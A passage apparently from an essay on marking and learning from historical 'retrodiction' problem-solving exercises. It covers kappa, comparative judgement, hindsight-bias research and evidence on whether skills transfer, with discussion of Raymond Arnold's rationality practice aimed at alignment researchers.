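To find *e*, we add the chance that both markers pass an attempt (0.5 × 0.5) to the chance that both fail it (0.5 × 0.5), which gives 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the markers achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean that they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

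The correction matters more when most attempts fail, as they will in a hard case. Suppose that each marker passes only 4 of the 40 attempts, and that they agree on 34. Their agreement is 85%, higher than before, but two markers who each passed 10% at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. The markers agree on 33 failures but only one pass, so their marks are almost useless for finding out who is good at framing.

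Kappa is also uncertain in small groups. With 40 attempts and a kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Calculating it for each criterion in the rubric is more informative than a single overall figure, because it can show that the markers agree about hidden assumptions, say, but have different ideas of what counts as a definition. They can then discuss a few examples and rewrite that line. (For marks of 0, 1 and 2, a weighted version of kappa treats a difference of one mark as less serious than a difference of two.)

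Two markers can agree closely and both be wrong. Markers who both reward any mention of long blocks in the noisy-line case would agree almost perfectly, as would two compatibilists marking essays on free will. Knowing the resolution may also bias both markers in the same direction, which kappa can't detect.

### Comparing attempts in pairs

Education researchers have developed another method, comparative judgement, for work that is hard to score with a rubric. A judge reads two pieces of work and decides which is better by some broad standard, such as "better conceptual understanding". A statistical model then turns many such decisions by several judges into a score for each piece. The method assumes that people are better at comparing than at rating. Jones and Davies point out that people give different estimates of an object's weight but agree on which of two objects is heavier. Similarly,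 a strict judge and a lenient one may choose the same piece, although they would give it different marks.

The usual model is named after Bradley and Terry. If two attempts have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

e^(*a* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*a* − *b*)).

In an example from Jones and Davies, one student scores 1.65 and another scores −0.72. The difference is 2.37, so a judge should prefer the first student's work about 91% of the time. The model starts from rough scores and adjusts them until they fit the judges' decisions as well as possible.

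The judges don't need to see every pair. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. For 40 attempts, this means 400 comparisons out of 780 possible pairs. If each takes three minutes, the judges need 20 hours in total, or four hours each for a team of five. A cohort of 16, like Iliad's, needs 160 comparisons but has only 120 different pairs, so more than one judge would have to see some of them.

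An organiser who doesn't want to fit a statistical model could count how often each attempt wins. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that simple scores of this kind made the results less reliable and less valid in about a fifth of cases.

To check reliability, researchers can randomly split the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group's decisions, and see how closely the scores match. In one study that Jones and Davies describe, two groups judged the same 18 test answers, and their scores had a correlation of about 0.90. Many studies report only scale separation reliability, a statistic that is easier to obtain and estimates how much of the spread in scores is real and how much is measurement error. It tends to be higher than the correlation between two groups of judges. Kinnear and colleagues still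 consider it a usable substitute, but recommend requiring at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

*How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, a student thesis from the University of Groningen, found high reliability for comparative judgement, and low to moderate agreement for marking with a rubric and for giving an overall mark. This is weak evidence that comparative judgement is better than a rubric, because the thesis used different statistics for the different methods, so its figures are not directly comparable.

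The scores also don't show what the judges were responding to. Buckley and Kimbell note in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that research on one form of the method has produced strong evidence of reliability but little evidence about how judges decide. They might prefer fluent writing, or more equations. Researchers can test for some of these preferences. In a study of mathematics students that Jones and Davies cite, the scores were related to mathematics grades but not to English grades, which suggests that the judges were not just rewarding good prose.

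The main drawback for a learner is that a score of 1.65 comes with no explanation, so a rubric is much better for the review after the reveal. Comparative judgement is more useful to an organiser who wants to know whether one group did better than another. An organiser can also use each method to check the other. In another study, researchers asked people to explain what mathematicians mean by "proof", a task quite close to writing a definition. Judges compared the answers, and the researchers then looked at which features of an answer predicted its score. An organiser could do the same with the five criteria. If expert judges don't favour attempts that state what would refute them, either the judges are overlooking something or that criterion is not worth two marks.

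An organiser can also add pieces of known quality to the pile, as some schools do with work from earlier years. For the problem of points, the organiser could rewrite the arguments of Pacioli, Tartaglia, Cardano and Fermat in the style of a modern student and mix them in with the learners' attempts. A score between Cardano's and Fermat's would then mean something outside that class. The judges may recognise Fermat's argument, however well it is disguised.

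## What knowing the answer does to learners and markers

Knowing the answer to a problem makes it hard to judge how difficult the problem was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. It affects markers from the start and learners once the answer is revealed. A learner may believe they almost solved a case they had barely understood, and a marker may read Shannon's theorem into a vague sentence.

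### Two ways to measure the bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe two standard experiments. In the memory design, people estimate how likely an event is, find out what happened, and then try to recall their estimate. If a football fan gives the home team a 50% chance, the team wins, and the fan later remembers having said 65%, the bias is 15 percentage points.

In the hypothetical design, two groups get the same information, but the researchers tell only one group the outcome and ask it to answer as if it didn't know. The bias is the difference between the two groups' average estimates. Since nobody has to make an estimate in advance, this design also suits markers, who may have known the resolution for years.

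Baruch Fischhoff used the hypothetical design in a famous set of experiments, published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one. (For three of these groups, the sentence was false.)

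| Outcome | Average estimate with no outcome given | Average estimate when the text gave this outcome as true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four different events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by 10.8 points on average. Knowing the reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. For example, the passage mentioned that British officers had learned to be careful only after some defeats. In one class, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

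The students may have learned something from the outcome, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. For one event, about a patient in therapy, four groups each read a different outcome, and their estimates for those outcomes add up to 153%. They had all read the same description, so if they had managed to ignore the outcomes, the total would have been close to 100%.

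Fischhoff also asked students to guess what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. The gap between the guesses and the actual answers was 8.7 points. A marker does something similar when judging how a problem looked to someone who hadn't seen the resolution.

He and Ruth Beyth also used the memory design. In early 1972 they asked people to estimate the chances of events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not.

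In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found the same effect with scientific results. People who knew the result of an experiment found it less surprising than people who had to consider the possible results in advance. The entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication, with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

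The record for the 1975 experiments is more mixed. FORRT's catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a successful 2021 replication with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60, but also two more recent attempts that failed.

Two reviews of the wider literature found a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups are equally large. The effect is roughly as large as the average benefit of trying a problem before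 the lesson.

The bias was larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. A retrodiction case is more like a case history, so the effect might be below average. But Guilbault and colleagues also found a larger effect for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Most people feel neutral about an outcome such as the capacity of a telegraph line, which might make the effect larger.

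### Doctors at case conferences

Some hospitals already run something much like a retrodiction exercise. In *Why I do not attend case conferences* (1973), the psychologist Paul Meehl complained about meetings where clinicians discuss a patient. Fischhoff says in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, that Meehl's essay inspired his research.

Hal Arkes described a type of hospital conference in *The Consequences of the Hindsight Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2013), quoted on a page called *Hindsight*. A young doctor receives all of a dead patient's records except the autopsy report, studies them for about a week, then presents the case to the medical staff, lists the possible diagnoses and chooses one. A pathologist then announces the correct diagnosis. The hospital picks difficult cases, so the presenter is often wrong. According to Arkes, many people in the audience then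 decide that the case was easy and criticise the presenter instead of learning from the case.

Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, interrupted several of these conferences to measure the effect in 160 physicians and trainees. (The abstract mentions four conferences, but Arkes later wrote that there were eight.) Half the audience gave probabilities for five possible diagnoses before the pathologist spoke. The other half gave theirs afterwards, and had to answer as if they had not heard the result.

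Of the doctors who answered before learning the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who answered afterwards. If the two halves were equally skilled, about two in five of the doctors who thought they would have ranked it first were mistaken.

Less experienced doctors consistently showed the bias, while more experienced doctors showed it only on easier cases. Arkes explains that on harder cases, the more experienced doctors realised they would probably have missed a very rare disease, or a common one with very unusual symptoms.

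Past confusions with short answers may mislead learners the most about how hard they were to resolve. Few learners will read Turing's proof and think they could have written it in an afternoon. But dividing the stakes of an unfinished match by counting the ways it could still go seems easy once somebody has suggested it, though good mathematicians missed the idea for 160 years.

The conferences also suggest that an organiser shouldn't have one learner present an attempt while the others only listen. When the listeners decide that the case was easy, they would have no written answer of their own to check that judgment against.

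### What the learner remembers

Suppose a learner working on Shannon's noisy line writes, "Perhaps the sender should treat the message as a whole instead of one bit at a time." After reading the resolution, the learner remembers having thought of encoding long blocks, which is Shannon's method and works even for random bits. But the sentence could also have meant using patterns in the message to correct errors, as we do when we correct "recieve" in a letter because we know how English words are spelled. That would not help with random bits, which have no such patterns. The learner may no longer know which idea they had in mind.

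Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias, and all of them can affect this learner:

- **Memory distortion:** "I wrote that we should use long blocks."
- **Inevitability:** "Once people thought about noisy lines, they had to find this."
- **Foreseeability:** "I would have got there with another hour."

Fischhoff explains that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them don't test their own assumptions hard enough and find little reason to change them. A learner who remembers being nearly right may find nothing to correct in the review.

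Some learners will blame themselves for missing something that now looks obvious, and others may decide that nobody could have seen it. Roese and Vohs report conflicting results on how people react to bad outcomes, and suggest that the reaction depends partly on whether they felt in control. People who felt in control tend to say "I never could have seen it coming", while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If so, a learner who fails may call the case impossible while the rest of the class calls it easy.

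A good explanation can make hindsight bias worse. According to Roese and Vohs, people show more of the bias when they can fit an outcome into a coherent story. A surprising outcome can also increase it, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. A good reveal is meant to provide such an explanation. Explaining the resolution badly would defeat the purpose, so the learner's thinking has to be recorded before the reveal begins.

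Finding out that they were right can make learners overconfident. In an experiment by Amy Bradfield and Gary Wells, which Roese and Vohs describe, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. The researchers told some of them that they had guessed correctly, and these people were more likely to say they had paid close attention and rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. A learner who happens to guess the right framing may similarly become too confident in their ability to frame problems, so organisers shouldn't rely on how learners rate their own skill after the reveal.

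Still, a learner who shows hindsight bias may have learned a great deal. In a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people estimated values for some objects, learned facts about them or about similar objects, and then recalled their original estimates. Their recalled estimates shifted towards the facts, but they also became better at estimating values for new objects. The same new knowledge may have caused both changes. An organiser can accept that learners will misremember their attempts, as long as nobody uses those memories to judge how well the learners did.

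### What the marker sees

Roese and Vohs begin with the example of a doctor who fails to find a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal. A later X-ray clearly shows it. A second doctor, who has seen the later image, testifies that the first doctor should have noticed the tumour on the earlier one.

A marker is in the same position as the second doctor. A marker who knows about long blocks can read them into an answer like "treat the message as a whole", and will be tempted to give marks for them. The marker may also be too harsh on a learner who writes that the rate must fall to zero as errors become rarer. That claim is false, but it was reasonable to believe it before Shannon's theorem.

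Jurors often make a similar mistake when they judge whether someone was negligent. Roese and Vohs cite many studies in which knowing about an accident made people judge the earlier decisions more severely. Fischhoff's results on relevance suggest one reason. After the reveal, a few facts in the case text look like obvious clues, so a learner who ignored them looks careless. (The person who wrote the case text has the same difficulty when deciding which facts to include.)

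Using experts as markers may not solve this. An early meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, with a larger sample and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relationship between expertise and bias. Experts may remember how confusing the problem once was, but they also know more ways to read a good argument into a vague sentence.

### Stories about the discoverer

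Once learners and markers know the answer, they usually want to know how the discoverer found it. With Turing, they can easily give too much credit to his thinking about people instead of functions. Church reached the same negative answer by thinking about functions, and we don't know how many logicians thought about people doing sums and made no progress.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued, in Roese and Vohs's summary, that people simplify the past because they know how it ended. We accept that many causes could combine to produce many outcomes in the future, but when we look back, we concentrate on the outcome that occurred and pick out one or two causes for it.

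In a LessWrong post about solving hard problems, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo discussed the insights of Darwin, Einstein and Turing. A commenter objected that he seemed to be comparing Darwin's and Einstein's finished theories with an unfinished one of Turing's. Ngo disagreed, saying that Darwin's and Einstein's insights had also needed months or years of further work before they became mature theories. Darwin's took decades.

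The commenter replied that Ngo's remarks about Turing could then apply to Darwin too, because Darwin had to add a lot to his first insight before he could defend it. He warned that an insight can look clean and powerful to people who know the whole theory, even if it was less compelling at first. He acknowledged that this was a claim about the history of science that people would have to investigate.

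Some cases in earlier sections support the commenter. Kepler at first rejected his third law, Gödel was dissatisfied with Church's definition of calculability, and Pascal misunderstood Fermat's method for three players. But these are a few famous examples, and other insights may have convinced people immediately.

The disagreement matters to people deciding which unfinished ideas in alignment deserve more work. Dropping ideas that don't look compelling from the beginning makes sense if good ideas usually do, but it would discard some of the best ideas if people only remember them as having looked compelling.

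An organiser can make the reveal more realistic by including letters and drafts in which the discoverer was unsure or wrong. Textbooks usually leave these out, so a learner who compares their messy attempt with a textbook proof may conclude that discoverers think completely differently.

### Records from before the reveal

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome reduced the average effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Longer courses might achieve more. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of teaching people to resist cognitive biases, with 10,941 participants, and found a small average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. But this average covers many biases, so it doesn't show that such training works for hindsight bias.

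A dated, written attempt is more dependable than anyone's memory of what the learner thought. The organiser should collect it, or at least copy it, before revealing the answer. Reasons are worth recording as well as the answer, since Roese and Vohs report that people recall an earlier answer more accurately if they thought about it in more detail when they gave it.

The written attempt prevents learners from misremembering what they wrote, but it doesn't settle what they meant by a vague sentence. To clarify this, the organiser can ask for a prediction before revealing the answer. For the noisy line, the learner could say what rate would be possible if only one bit in a billion may be wrong, and whether the answer changes when the message is random bits. Someone who meant "correct the spelling mistakes" will answer differently from someone who meant "encode long blocks".

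The learner can also give probabilities for several rival framings. For the problem of points, the organiser could hand out this list:

| How should the players divide the stakes? | Learner's probability |
|---|---|
| By the rounds each has won | 40% |
| By the size of the lead and the length of the match | 15% |
| By the rounds each still needs | 20% |
| However a judge thinks best, since there is no correct division | 15% |
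| None of these | 10% |

Suppose a learner gave 20% to "the rounds each still needs" but later remembers giving 35%. The record shows the 15-point bias and how surprising the resolution should have been. By the measure used for words in a case text, the surprise at 20% is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits, while at the misremembered 35% it is only about 1.5 bits.

The list reveals the right framing, so the learner should see it only after handing in the written attempt. The attempt then shows whether the learner thought of the framing, and the probability shows whether they found it convincing when somebody else suggested it. A learner who fails to think of good framings probably needs different practice from one who thinks of them but rejects them.

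People who gave probabilities for the events of Nixon's trips later misremembered what probabilities they had given. The learner therefore has to look at the old figures again after the reveal, preferably after trying to recall them.

### Defending the answer that lost

Another remedy is to have people explain how a different outcome could have occurred. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues, 1988), 194 neuropsychologists read a patient's case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. The researchers told some of them that a particular diagnosis was correct, and asked some to give a reason why each of the three might be true. According to Roese and Vohs, giving reasons reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Slovic and Fischhoff had found a similar reduction for scientific results.

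Roese and Vohs consider this method consistently effective. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, report less of it than other studies. Their comparison could miss a method that works, because it combines different methods and because researchers may have tested them on tasks that produce unusually strong bias. Studies that give the same task to people with and without a particular method are better evidence of its effect, but they don't show whether it works for a learner reviewing an afternoon's work on probability.

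Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In several experiments, people showed less bias when they had to give two explanations of how things could have turned out differently than when they had to give ten. Ten are hard to think of, and people seem to take this difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three.

Mathematical cases need a change to the method. A patient could have had a different disease, but Shannon's theorem could not have been false. Learners can instead look for a nearby question to which the rejected answer is correct:

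- Pacioli's rule is a sensible way for business partners to divide profits when both have put in money.
- The combined table is the right one to use for the blood-pressure version of Simpson's paradox.
- The rate of a noisy line really does fall towards zero if the sender has to encode a fixed number of bits at a time.

This gives the learner a fair reason why intelligent people accepted the old framing. It also identifies the assumption that made it fail, which is what the review is meant to find. An organiser could give markers the same task before they start marking, requiring them to think of one good argument for each common mistake.

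### Markers who know less

People can't ignore what they know, so it is safer for an organiser to strip the attempts of names and any mention of what the learner had studied before markers see them. Suppose two learners write "treat the message as a whole", and one of them has taken a course in information theory. A marker who knows this may assume that this learner meant long blocks, but not assume the same of the other. The organiser can record who already knew the resolution and compare the groups after the marking.

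The marker's own knowledge of the resolution can still affect the marks. A reader who has seen the case text but not the answer could restate each attempt in plain words and list anything that seems unclear. The marker would then compare the restatement with the answer key and justify any credit for ideas the reader didn't find. This takes more time, and an inexperienced reader may miss a good idea expressed in difficult mathematics, so the marker should still have the original attempt.

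The organiser can also use the hypothetical design to measure how strongly the resolution affects marking. Two groups of readers get the same case text and attempts, but only one gets the resolution. Both judge how reasonable each framing was, given the case text alone. If the informed readers are much harsher on wrong framings, or more impressed by vague ones, the difference is an estimate of the bias.

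For an obscure case, the organiser could copy Fischhoff and give a third group a false resolution, and tell them the truth afterwards. If these readers find hints of the false resolution in the same sentences where others find hints of the real one, those sentences are too vague to deserve credit. This is probably too much work for an ordinary course, but it would be useful in a study of whether people can mark these exercises fairly.

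### Using hindsight on purpose

Learners need hindsight to improve. Raymond Arnold, who writes about reasoning practice on LessWrong, proposes a review called "Think It Faster", in which people ask how they could have reached an answer sooner. This seems to encourage hindsight bias, because people assume a faster route existed and use the answer to look for it.

Roese and Vohs explain that it is sensible to use new knowledge for present and future decisions, but a mistake to use it to judge what somebody should have known earlier. The doctor with the later X-ray should use it to treat the patient, but not to decide whether a colleague was careless. Similarly, once the original attempt has been marked and the marks can't change, a learner can safely ask "What should I try next time?", but asking "Should I have seen this?" is much riskier.

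The learner also has to be careful with sentences that begin "If only". Thinking about how things could have gone differently can reduce hindsight bias, but Roese and Vohs report that it increases the bias when it supplies one satisfying cause. For example, "If only I had thought of long blocks, I would have solved it" is true, but it only repeats the answer and makes the solution seem closer than it was.

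A useful lesson should describe a step the learner could have taken without knowing the answer. For the noisy line, it might be "List the restrictions my method obeys, and check which the question requires." The learner could have done this with the case text alone, and would have found that the question didn't require protecting each bit separately.

Before adopting a lesson, the learner can test it on a case where the usual opinion was right. "Reject whatever everybody assumes" would have helped with the noisy line, but it would also have sent people back to trying to square the circle with a ruler and compass. "Check which restrictions the question requires" is a better lesson, because the ruler and compass are part of the question. The learner should also estimate how long the new habit takes. A ten-minute check is worth trying even if it only helps occasionally, but one that takes a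 day has to help more often.

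## Whether the skill carries over to open problems

A habit such as checking which restrictions a question requires is only worth learning if it helps with questthat nobody has answered yet. Psychologists call improvement on a task other than the one practised "transfer". Retrodiction exercises require a lot of transfer, because learners practise on problems about gambling or telegraph lines and then have to think about machines that pursue goals.

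### Two weeks of physics puzzles

The closest thing to a trial in the alignment community is an experiment Raymond Arnold ran on himself in 2023. He used *Thinking Physics*, a textbook of multiple-choice puzzles that need little mathematics. One of them, "The Expansion of Nothing", asks what happens to a hole in a piece of metal when the metal heats up. The hole gets bigger, although it is easy to think that the metal would expand into it and make it smaller. A circle drawn on a solid plate grows with the rest of the plate when heated, and cutting out the disc first makes no difference.

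Arnold aimed to reach 95% confidence in an answer before looking it up, and to be right that often. He advised people to write down a probability for every option first. He suggested spending twenty minutes on a puzzle alone, twenty with a partner, and another twenty discussing how they could have solved it better. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he writes that he graded himself mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think.

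He had expected to need six to eight weeks to become significantly better, but spent only two. He then tested himself on five new questions, working alone and allowing several days for each, and got one wrong. He believed that he had improved and that he knew why he had missed that question. Part of it still confused him, but he was exhausted and running out of time.

Five questions are too few to measure skill precisely. Someone who gets 95% of such puzzles right would miss at least one of the five about 23% of the time. Someone who gets half of them right would answer four or more correctly about 19% of the time, so Arnold's score is compatible with either level of skill. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, since a person who is right 80% of the time gets all five right in about a third of attempts.

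Arnold reported no comparable test from before he practiced. He later recalled that at first he often checked the answer as soon as he ran out of ideas, and was wrong more often than right. But he gave himself much longer for the final test, so some of the improvement may have come from slowing down.

Another LessWrong user tried the approach on Snakebird, a puzzle game whose six bonus levels they had never beaten. The bonus levels still seemed impossible after the user played a few ordinary levels, but after thirty, the user beat all six in about three days. This is a better comparison than Arnold's because the hard levels stayed the same. However, it shows improvement only within a single game, and the user admitted to not following the method strictly, so thirty levels of ordinary play might have had the same effect.

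### A year later

In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), Arnold describes what he learned from a wider range of exercises, including difficult science questions, strategy games and the puzzle game Baba Is You. He found several skills useful both in the exercises and in his job, which involves designing forum software. Some are ordinary, such as taking naps and using more paper when a problem is too complicated to hold in mind. Others are closer to research, such as considering at least three hypotheses at once and planning backwards from what success would look like.

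One skill on the list is knowing what deconfusion feels like. Arnold writes that he eventually noticed a difference between being fairly sure of an answer and having a clear model that would make any other answer surprising. He still made mistakes after that, mostly through impatience, but he could tell when parts of his model were vague.

This skill would be very valuable in alignment research if it carried over. A researcher who can feel the vagueness in their own definition of "agent" doesn't have to wait for a colleague to point it out. But Arnold learned to trust the feeling by checking it against an answer page, and a researcher working on agents has no known answers to check against. The free will problem showed that people can also feel finished with a question when they aren't. A feeling that is reliable for physics puzzles might be much less reliable for philosophy without anyone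 noticing for years.

A reader asked Arnold how he knew that skills from constrained puzzles carried over to real planning. The reader said it would be convincing if the tools had helped someone with a big problem they had been stuck on for a while. Arnold replied that he basically never felt stuck on impossible-looking problems any more, but he said this wasn't much evidence because people easily deceive themselves about whether their approach is good.

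He had slightly better evidence from a prediction he made six months earlier. He had given a 10% chance that, in the week before the deadline, he would suggest to a colleague that they make several plans and choose the best. He did so several times that week. He had kept the habit, which many people don't do after a workshop, but this doesn't show that his colleagues' plans got any better.

### The dispute about feedback

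Arnold's larger aim in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* is to train "research taste in novel domains". He was thinking particularly of alignment, where respected researchers disagree even about what counts as progress. He proposes practising on problems that give quick, clear feedback, then continuing to look for exercises closer to the real work. Two commenters thought this could do harm.

The first commenter argued that feedback works well in engineering because engineers know what they are trying to build, so they can compare the current version with the goal and reduce the difference. Early in a science, people don't yet know what they are aiming for. When Charles Darwin set out on the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost every other naturalist, that species were permanent. The commenter asked what feedback could have led him to the idea that species change when he wasn't considering it.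 A *Thinking Physics* puzzle gives no practice at finding the right question, because somebody has already found it.

The commenter also worried about premature formalisation. People who want clear feedback need a clear objective, so they may replace a confusing idea with the nearest one that already has a definition. Early science often requires someone to stay confused for years, with little to show colleagues or funders. The commenter pointed out that the books in which Darwin and Sadi Carnot founded their fields contain almost no mathematics. The commenter thought alignment was at a similar stage, since researchers have no precise, agreed meaning for "intelligence", "agency" or "deception".

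The second commenter thought that a focus on feedback was closer to what had already gone wrong with alignment research than to what was missing. In their experience, people who practise with quick feedback end up working on trivial problems, such as simple video games or solved science questions. The commenter accepted that some skill might transfer, but expected it to help mostly with other trivial problems, where somebody already knows the solution or at least how to look for it. They admitted that Michael Faraday was an awkward counterexample, because he got excellent feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding the next question.

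Arnold answered that he was talking about training, and agreed that researchers shouldn't choose their research by how quickly it gives feedback. He said many people already drift towards machine-learning experiments because the results are easy to show. The main alternative seemed to be following one's curiosity for months or years and hoping to have good taste. He also agreed that *Thinking Physics* was inadequate, and said he would regard the project as failing if it hadn't produced much better exercises within six months. He added that he would be extremely surprised if his critics spent a day designing exercises for early science and came up with nothing worth trying.

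### What a retrodiction exercise changes

A retrodiction exercise is one possible answer to Arnold's challenge, and it deals with part of the first objection. In a case text on Simpson's paradox, the learner has to discover that the useful question is what happens when we give a treatment. The learner still gets more help than Darwin had, because someone has chosen the facts and put the confusion on a single page, while Darwin had to notice for himself that there was something to explain.

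The worry about premature formalisation is harder to dismiss. The main cases in earlier sections, from the division of stakes to the capacity of a noisy line, all ended in mathematics. Someone who practises only on these will learn to expect a formula, and the proposed marking scheme rewards a definition written within an afternoon. An organiser could reduce the problem by including cases from biology or geology that were resolved by an idea in plain words. The marker could also give credit to a learner who explains why a term is not ready for a definition.

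An afternoon exercise can't teach someone to remain confused for three years, and it might make this harder by getting people used to learning the answer the same day. Arnold's advice to plan backwards from success has a similar limit, since someone with an unclear question doesn't know what success would look like.

The second commenter's objection applies fully to retrodiction exercises. They all use solved problems, so only further evidence can show whether the skill carries over to unsolved ones.

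### Knowing when to give up

Another weakness of historical cases is that somebody eventually solved them. A learner who fails at Hilbert's problem finds out afterwards that success was possible, and after ten such cases would naturally conclude that persistence works. But in real research, a question may be meaningless, or may depend on tools that nobody will have for fifty years.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that current methods can solve a problem, and that if they can, each month of work has a 50% chance of success. After one month without success, the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen to

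(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%.

After three months of failure, the chance that the problem has a solution is about 5%, and the researcher should probably work on something else. In a course where every case has a solution, that chance stays at 100% however long the learner has failed.

As a partial remedy, Arnold plans to have people record, while they work, whether they expect their current approach to succeed or reach a dead end. This gives them practice in abandoning an approach, which is useful in any kind of research, but it doesn't teach them to abandon a problem.

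To help learners practise choosing what to work on, an organiser could mix in questions that a field was right to drop. Nineteenth-century physicists put a lot of work into studying the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves, before Einstein's 1905 theory made it unnecessary. The organiser could describe several research programmes of the period and ask which of them deserve another ten years. Some cases could also be problems that are still unsolved, as long as learners don't know in advance which ones. Learners would get less feedback on these cases, but more realistic practice in deciding how to spend their time.

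### The fortress and the tumour

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people can use the solution from one problem to solve another. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in front of it, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

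Before this, some participants had read a story about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it were mined, so that a large force would set off the mines but small groups could pass safely. The general divided his army and sent a small group down each road, and they all arrived together. The same solution works for the tumour, but only a minority of these participants used it. When the experimenters told them that the story might help, most of them did.

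So the participants could apply the idea, but it didn't occur to them to do so, even though they had read the story only minutes earlier. A researcher who worked through Shannon's theorem in March is even less likely to think of it when stuck on a question about agents in October, and nobody will be there to give a hint.

An organiser can at least try to supply the hint in advance. Gick and Holyoak later found that people who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use that solution than people who had read only one. After several cases, learners could write down what two of the resolutions have in common, as in the last of Garrabrant's diagonalisation exercises. They could also keep a short list of questions from their reviews and go through it when stuck on their own research. Arnold similarly asks people at his workshops, after the puzzles, how the skills connect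 to their jobs.

### Help that people don't notice

Earlier experience can also help without anyone noticing. In 1996, Christian Schunn and Kevin Dunbar published an experiment that used Dunbar's genetics task. People doing the task look for a gene that switches enzyme production on, but the enzyme is actually controlled by two genes that block its production. Before attempting it, 80 students at McGill University spent a day on an easier problem about why some viruses are dormant.

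The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. In one, students ran simulated experiments and discovered that an enzyme blocks the virus. Another group only heard this explanation. In the other two groups, the enzyme either switched the virus on or had no effect. The next day, all the students worked on the genetics task, which had a different subject and computer display. The researchers left out three students who hadn't solved the virus problem.

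| What students learned about the enzyme on day one | Solved the genetics problem on day two |
|---|---|
| It blocks the virus (they discovered this) | 8 of 19 |
| It blocks the virus (the researchers told them) | 8 of 20 |
| It switches the virus on | 5 of 18 |
| It has no effect on the virus | 3 of 20 |

In the two groups that had encountered blocking on the first day, 41% of students solved the genetics problem, compared with 21% in the other groups. Students in the first two groups were also more likely to suggest blocking as soon as the evidence pointed to it. But none of them mentioned the virus problem while thinking aloud as they worked. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the first day had helped, 37% of all the students thought it had, and these students were no more likely than the rest to have solved the genetics problem.

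Schunn and Dunbar attribute the result to priming, in which recent use of a concept makes it come to mind more easily. The students already knew about inhibition from their psychology courses. They did not design better experiments on the second day, so they don't seem to have learned a better method.

The evidence is fairly weak. The paper reports the difference in success as significant, but the usual two-sided test gives about a 6% probability of a difference this large arising by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 40 percentage points. The second problem also came only a day after the first and had the same central idea.

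If the result is right, a learner who has just seen Cantor reuse a list to construct something outside it may think of this trick sooner in a related problem. This is a benefit, but a much narrower one than being better at framing. It requires the open problem to need an idea that one of the cases happened to contain. The students who merely heard about the enzyme did as well as those who discovered it, so for this purpose an organiser could skip the attempt and tell people about many useful concepts. (The virus problem was very easy, however, so the comparison says little about the value of a long struggle.)

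The students' answers to the question about the first day also make self-reports like Arnold's harder to interpret. People may say an exercise helped when it didn't, or benefit from one without realising it.

### What experienced scientists take with them

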